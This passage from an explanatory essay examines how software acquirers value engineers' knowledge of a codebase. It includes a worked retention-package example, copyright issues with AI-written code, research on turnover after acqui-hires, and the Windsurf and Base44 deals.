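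Buyers increasingly take out insurance against the seller breaking its promises. These policies normally exclude problems the buyer knew about before signing, so for any problem the inspection finds, the buyer still needs a lower price or a separate promise from the seller to pay for it.

### What it is worth to keep two engineers

Suppose the inspection shows that only two engineers understand the invoicing firm's tax and payment code. The buyer estimates a 50% chance that they will leave within two years, which would cost $6 million in delays, mistakes and rebuilding. A retention package, which pays them only if they stay, would cut that chance to 20%. These figures are invented.

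```
expected loss without the package   0.50 × $6 million = $3.0 million
expected loss with the package      0.20 × $6 million = $1.2 million
most the package can be worth                           $1.8 million
```

The buyer gains $0.8 million on average if the package costs $1 million, but is better off accepting the risk if the engineers want $2 million. This calculation assumes that both engineers leave or both stay. Losing only one would probably cost much less than half of the $6 million, since the other could teach a replacement.

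The buyer can also reduce the damage that a departure would do. Suppose the two engineers spend a month after the sale writing down the reasons behind their code and training colleagues, which lowers the cost of losing them to $4 million:

| What the buyer does | Chance of losing them | Cost of losing them | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | $6 million | $3.0 million |
| Retention package | 20% | $6 million | $1.2 million |
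| Handover | 50% | $4 million | $2.0 million |
| Both | 20% | $4 million | $0.8 million |

After the handover, the package is worth at most $1.2 million. The buyer has less reason to pay any one person to stay if the team has written down or shared what it knows.

A retention package can only keep knowledge that somebody has. If Ben committed the payment page without reading it, paying him to stay won't preserve any understanding of it. The buyer will have to pay someone to work out how the page behaves, so it should deduct that cost from the price. Transaction Advisors reports that some of the most effective deal teams give extra retention money to developers who produced a lot of good code. With agent-written code, both that method and the truck factor could credit Ben for the agent's work and overlook a colleague who wrote less but understands more.

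### Copyright in AI-written code

A seller normally promises that it owns its software. In the United States, copyright protects only what a human author created. The US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that prompts alone don't make someone the author of what an AI system produces, because they give the person too little control over the result. A person can still own the parts they wrote themselves and the creative changes they made to the AI's output. Other countries' rules differ.

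A product built by accepting everything an agent wrote may contain long stretches of code with no copyright owner. Careful review makes the code safer but does little for the copyright claim if the reviewer changes nothing. Contracts in which employees and contractors sign over their rights don't solve the problem, because they can't transfer a copyright that doesn't exist.

saas.group mentions two further complications. Contractors may have used AI tools under accounts that the seller doesn't control, and a model sometimes reproduces code that belongs to someone else under a restrictive licence. It expects sellers' promises to include statements about AI use. The wording might change like this:

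| Usual promise | Why AI-written code is a problem | Possible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| The company owns the copyright in all its software | Parts may have no copyright | The company owns whatever rights exist, and lists the parts that AI wrote |
| Everyone who worked on the software has signed over their rights | A contractor's AI tool may have its own terms | The company also lists the AI tools and accounts that its staff and contractors used |
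| The software copies nobody else's code | A model may have reproduced some | The company has scanned for copied code and will pay for any claims |

A seller who signs the usual contract promises without checking that they are true may be in breach on the day of the sale, even if the product works perfectly.

The missing copyright hurts the buyer more if outsiders can see the code. The invoicing firm keeps its server code on its own machines, and trade secret law can protect valuable information that a company keeps secret, even if AI wrote it. Anyone can read the code that runs in customers' browsers, so a rival might be free to copy the AI-written parts. Even full copyright would not stop a rival from having an agent write new code that does the same job.

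### Why companies buy teams, and how many people stay

Some buyers want a start-up's staff and have little use for its product. Coyle and Polsky interviewed Silicon Valley founders, investors, buyers and lawyers for *Acqui-hiring* (2013), the first academic account of such deals. They asked why a large company would buy a start-up when it could simply offer the engineers jobs. This is especially puzzling in California, where agreements not to work for a competitor are generally unenforceable (Fortune, *Attack of the acqui-hires*, 2012).

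Coyle and Polsky argue that companies buy start-ups for their engineers, rather than hiring the engineers away, mainly because of social pressure. People in Silicon Valley deal with the same investors and founders repeatedly, and anyone who strips a start-up of its engineers risks their disapproval. Tax rules and the way people perceive gains and losses also make the deals more attractive. The hardest negotiation is over how to divide the money between the engineers and the start-up's investors. Coyle and Polsky found no settled custom, but expected one to develop in which investors at least get their money back.

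That division matters for codebase knowledge because money paid to investors does not help retain the employees who know the code. According to Cooley GO's *Acqui-hire basics*, a law firm's guide, most of the price usually goes to packages for the employees, and buyers often calculate the price per engineer. A companion guide, *What to know before acquihiring a team*, warns that no incentive guarantees that a particular person will stay. It advises buyers to ask whether they can take back stock that an employee has not yet earned, and what else in the company would keep its value if the team left.

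#### Measuring departures

Kim (2020), in *Organizational Mismatch*, used US Census Bureau records to measure how many employees leave after their company is acquired. The data cover 3,700 high-tech start-ups under ten years old that were acquired between 1990 and 2011. Kim compared about 230,000 of their workers with the same buyers' regular hires from the same year, matched by earnings, age and sex. In the first year after the acquisition, 34% of the acquired workers left, compared with 12% of the matched hires. The gap narrowed in later years.

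Kim's explanation is that ordinary recruits choose their new employer, whereas most acquired workers have no say in the sale. To test this, Kim looked at where each company's former employees had gone. Kim counted a start-up and its buyer as mismatched if people who left the start-up joined other young companies more often than people who left the buyer did. Acquired workers in mismatched deals were about 50% more likely to leave in the first year than those in other deals. Such a mismatch made no significant difference among ordinary recruits.

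The records don't show whether a worker resigned or lost their job. Kim excluded the people who did not work for the buyer for at least two quarters, about 10% of the acquired workers, and found that those who left later were no more likely than other leavers to become unemployed. This suggests dismissals don't explain most of the gap. The main results also exclude founders and others who joined in the start-up's first quarter. These people often know the code best, but including them gave similar results.

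Higher earners were more likely to leave than their colleagues. Ng and Stuart (2022), in *Acquired employees versus hired employees*, used more than 30 million résumés to follow staff of venture-backed start-ups acquired over two decades. They also found much higher turnover among acquired staff than among matched recruits. The difference grew with seniority and education, and departures were highest in executive, technical, business development and sales roles. In Analysis Group's *Does Acquihiring Lead to Better Outcomes in the Technology Sector?*, Stuart explains that many of these people had chosen to work at a small company, and that they may also have made enough money from the sale to leave.

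KPMG's *Talent flight* (2023) gives even higher figures. At 19 technology companies whose sales were announced in 2020, 32% to 36% of employees left each year before the announcement and 55% to 71% afterwards. KPMG sells advice on mergers, and it had no comparison group for this result. The later period also includes 2021 and 2022, when an unusually large number of technology workers changed jobs, so the sales may explain only part of the rise.

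Buyers can improve staff retention after an acquisition. In Kim's data, companies that bought start-ups repeatedly became better at keeping the staff. *Startup Acquisitions as a Hiring Strategy*, the published version of the study, reports that the gap in departure rates between acquired staff and regular hires was smaller for people who had been at the start-up longer, for teams whose founders stayed, and for start-ups that the buyer kept separate. Keeping a start-up separate involves a trade-off, because the buyer's engineers have fewer chances to learn its code.

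The deals in these studies all predate coding agents, and the studies measure how many people left, not how much the software suffered. Since a third of ordinary acquired staff left within one year, a 50% chance of losing two key engineers is a plausible assumption for the worked example, but none of the studies can support the $6 million figure.

### Two deals: Windsurf and Base44

In July 2025, Google paid a reported $2.4 billion in a deal with Windsurf, a start-up that made an AI code editor. Obhan and Chimni explain in *The company is not the capability* that Google hired the chief executive and the core research leaders and took a non-exclusive licence to the technology, but did not buy the company. Others could therefore go on using the technology. Days later Cognition, the maker of Devin, bought what remained of Windsurf.

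Wix, an Israeli company that helps people build websites, had bought Base44 a month earlier. Base44 sells a vibe-coding tool that lets people build applications by describing them, though this doesn't show how its own code was written. It was about six months old. *Wix acquires AI coding startup Base44 for $80M* (Çelebi, 2025) reports that it had eight employees, while *Wix acquires Israeli vibe coding co Base44* (Globes, 2025) reports six, all hired the month before.

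| | Google | Cognition | Wix |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Windsurf's chief executive and research leaders | Most of Windsurf's team | Base44's founder and staff |
| Product and rights | A licence that others can also hold | The product, brand and intellectual property | The whole product |
| Customers | None | More than 350 businesses | About 250,000 users |

Windsurf's product kept its value after its chief executive and research leaders left, at least while most of the engineers who worked on it moved to Cognition. According to Huxiu's *Cognition AI完成超10亿美元融资，估值达260亿美元* (2026), buying Windsurf more than doubled Cognition's annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its subscriptions. The combined business's recurring revenue from large customers grew by over 30% in the next seven weeks. Investors valued Cognition at $10.2 billion in September 2025 and at $26 billion the following May,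 though part of that rise came from Devin's own growth.

When Wix bought Base44, much of the price depended on employees staying or on the business's later results. Wix (2025) announced an initial price of about $80 million, of which about $25 million (31%) was for retention bonuses to Base44's employees that year, with further payments until 2029 if the business met its targets. Globes' *Wix pays $38m earnout payments for Base44* instead gives a total of about $92 million, with $18 million in cash near signing and the rest dependent on targets. Base44's staff had only just joined, so its founder, Maor Shlomo, probably held nearly all the knowledge of the product.

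Wix kept Base44 as a distinct product, as Kim's results would favour, and paid Shlomo and some employees $38 million in shares in early 2026 after the business reached its sales targets. EconoTimes' *Wix Trims 2026 Free Cash Flow Margin Outlook to Near 16%* (2026) reports that Base44's annual recurring revenue reached $100 million in March and was near $250 million in November. Wix also spent $90 million on advertising Base44 in the first quarter, and lowered its cash forecast because of the product's marketing and sales costs. The growth shows that Wix bought a product people wanted, but not how much the team's knowledge of the code contributed.

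Deals like Google's, often called reverse acqui-hires, have become common among large technology companies. In December 2025, Nvidia agreed to a $20 billion deal to license the chip start-up Groq's technology and hire its top staff. *Reverse Acqui-Hires and the Quiet Consolidation of Big Tech* (Shannon, 2026) argues that companies structure deals this way to avoid merger review. That may not always work. When Microsoft hired the core team of Inflection AI in 2024, Britain's competition authority decided that it could review the deal as a merger, and then cleared it.

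Paying to secure people doesn't guarantee that they will stay. Jucan (2026) reports in *Geniul în AI pentru care Google a plătit 2,7 miliarde de dolari* that the AI researcher Noam Shazeer left Google for its biggest rival less than two years after Google paid $2.7 billion to secure him.

### Whether agents make knowledgeable people worth more or less

If anyone can produce software, people who understand a system might become more valuable, because knowledge of what it should do, what it must not do and why it is built the way it is would still be scarce. Oltmans takes a similar view, that knowledge of an industry now protects a company better than a large codebase.

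Capable agents might instead make the original developers easier to replace, by recovering much of what a new engineer used to learn from colleagues. In Pan and colleagues' experiment, agents managed without the original developers on small projects.

In the worked example, these views affect the $6 million estimate for the cost of losing the two engineers. If agents could recover half of what the engineers know, losing them would cost $3 million and the retention package would be worth at most $0.9 million. But if the firm used agents to write far more code, and the same two engineers were still the only people who understood the product, losing them might cost $12 million and the package could be worth $3.6 million. Both could happen at the same firm, with agents recovering the knowledge recorded in the code and its history while undocumented decisions keep accumulating.

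The largest deals seem to support the first view, but we can learn very little from their prices about what knowledge of a codebase is worth. *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup to catch up* (Dina, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Google was in talks on a deal worth more than $1.5 billion for Mechanize, a start-up of about 35 people that trains AI agents to write software. That would be about $43 million per person. But Google wanted people who know how to build better AI, which is a skill they can take to any employer, while knowing why the invoicing firm's payment page waits one minute is useful only for that page. In the Windsurf deal, Google took the researchers and left behind the product and most of its engineers.

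Cognition's purchase doesn't settle the question either, because Cognition kept most of Windsurf's engineers and so didn't test whether agents could replace them. Bain's prototype shows that code has become easier to copy, which is compatible with both views. Wix laid off nearly 1,000 employees in 2026 while its revenue was growing, according to Globes' *After the upsets, Wix beats analysts on revenue and earnings* (2026). But its share price had also fallen sharply that spring, and the layoffs alone don't show that agents took over the work.

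Deals for ordinary business software would be better evidence. If knowledge of a codebase is becoming more valuable, buyers would probably put a growing share of the price into keeping engineers, and lose money when those engineers resign. If agents are replacing that knowledge, buyers would probably spend less on retention and dismiss more of the engineers they acquire, with little harm to the product. Researchers could repeat Kim's study on deals made since 2025, but the Census records don't separate resignations from dismissals, so they would need other data.
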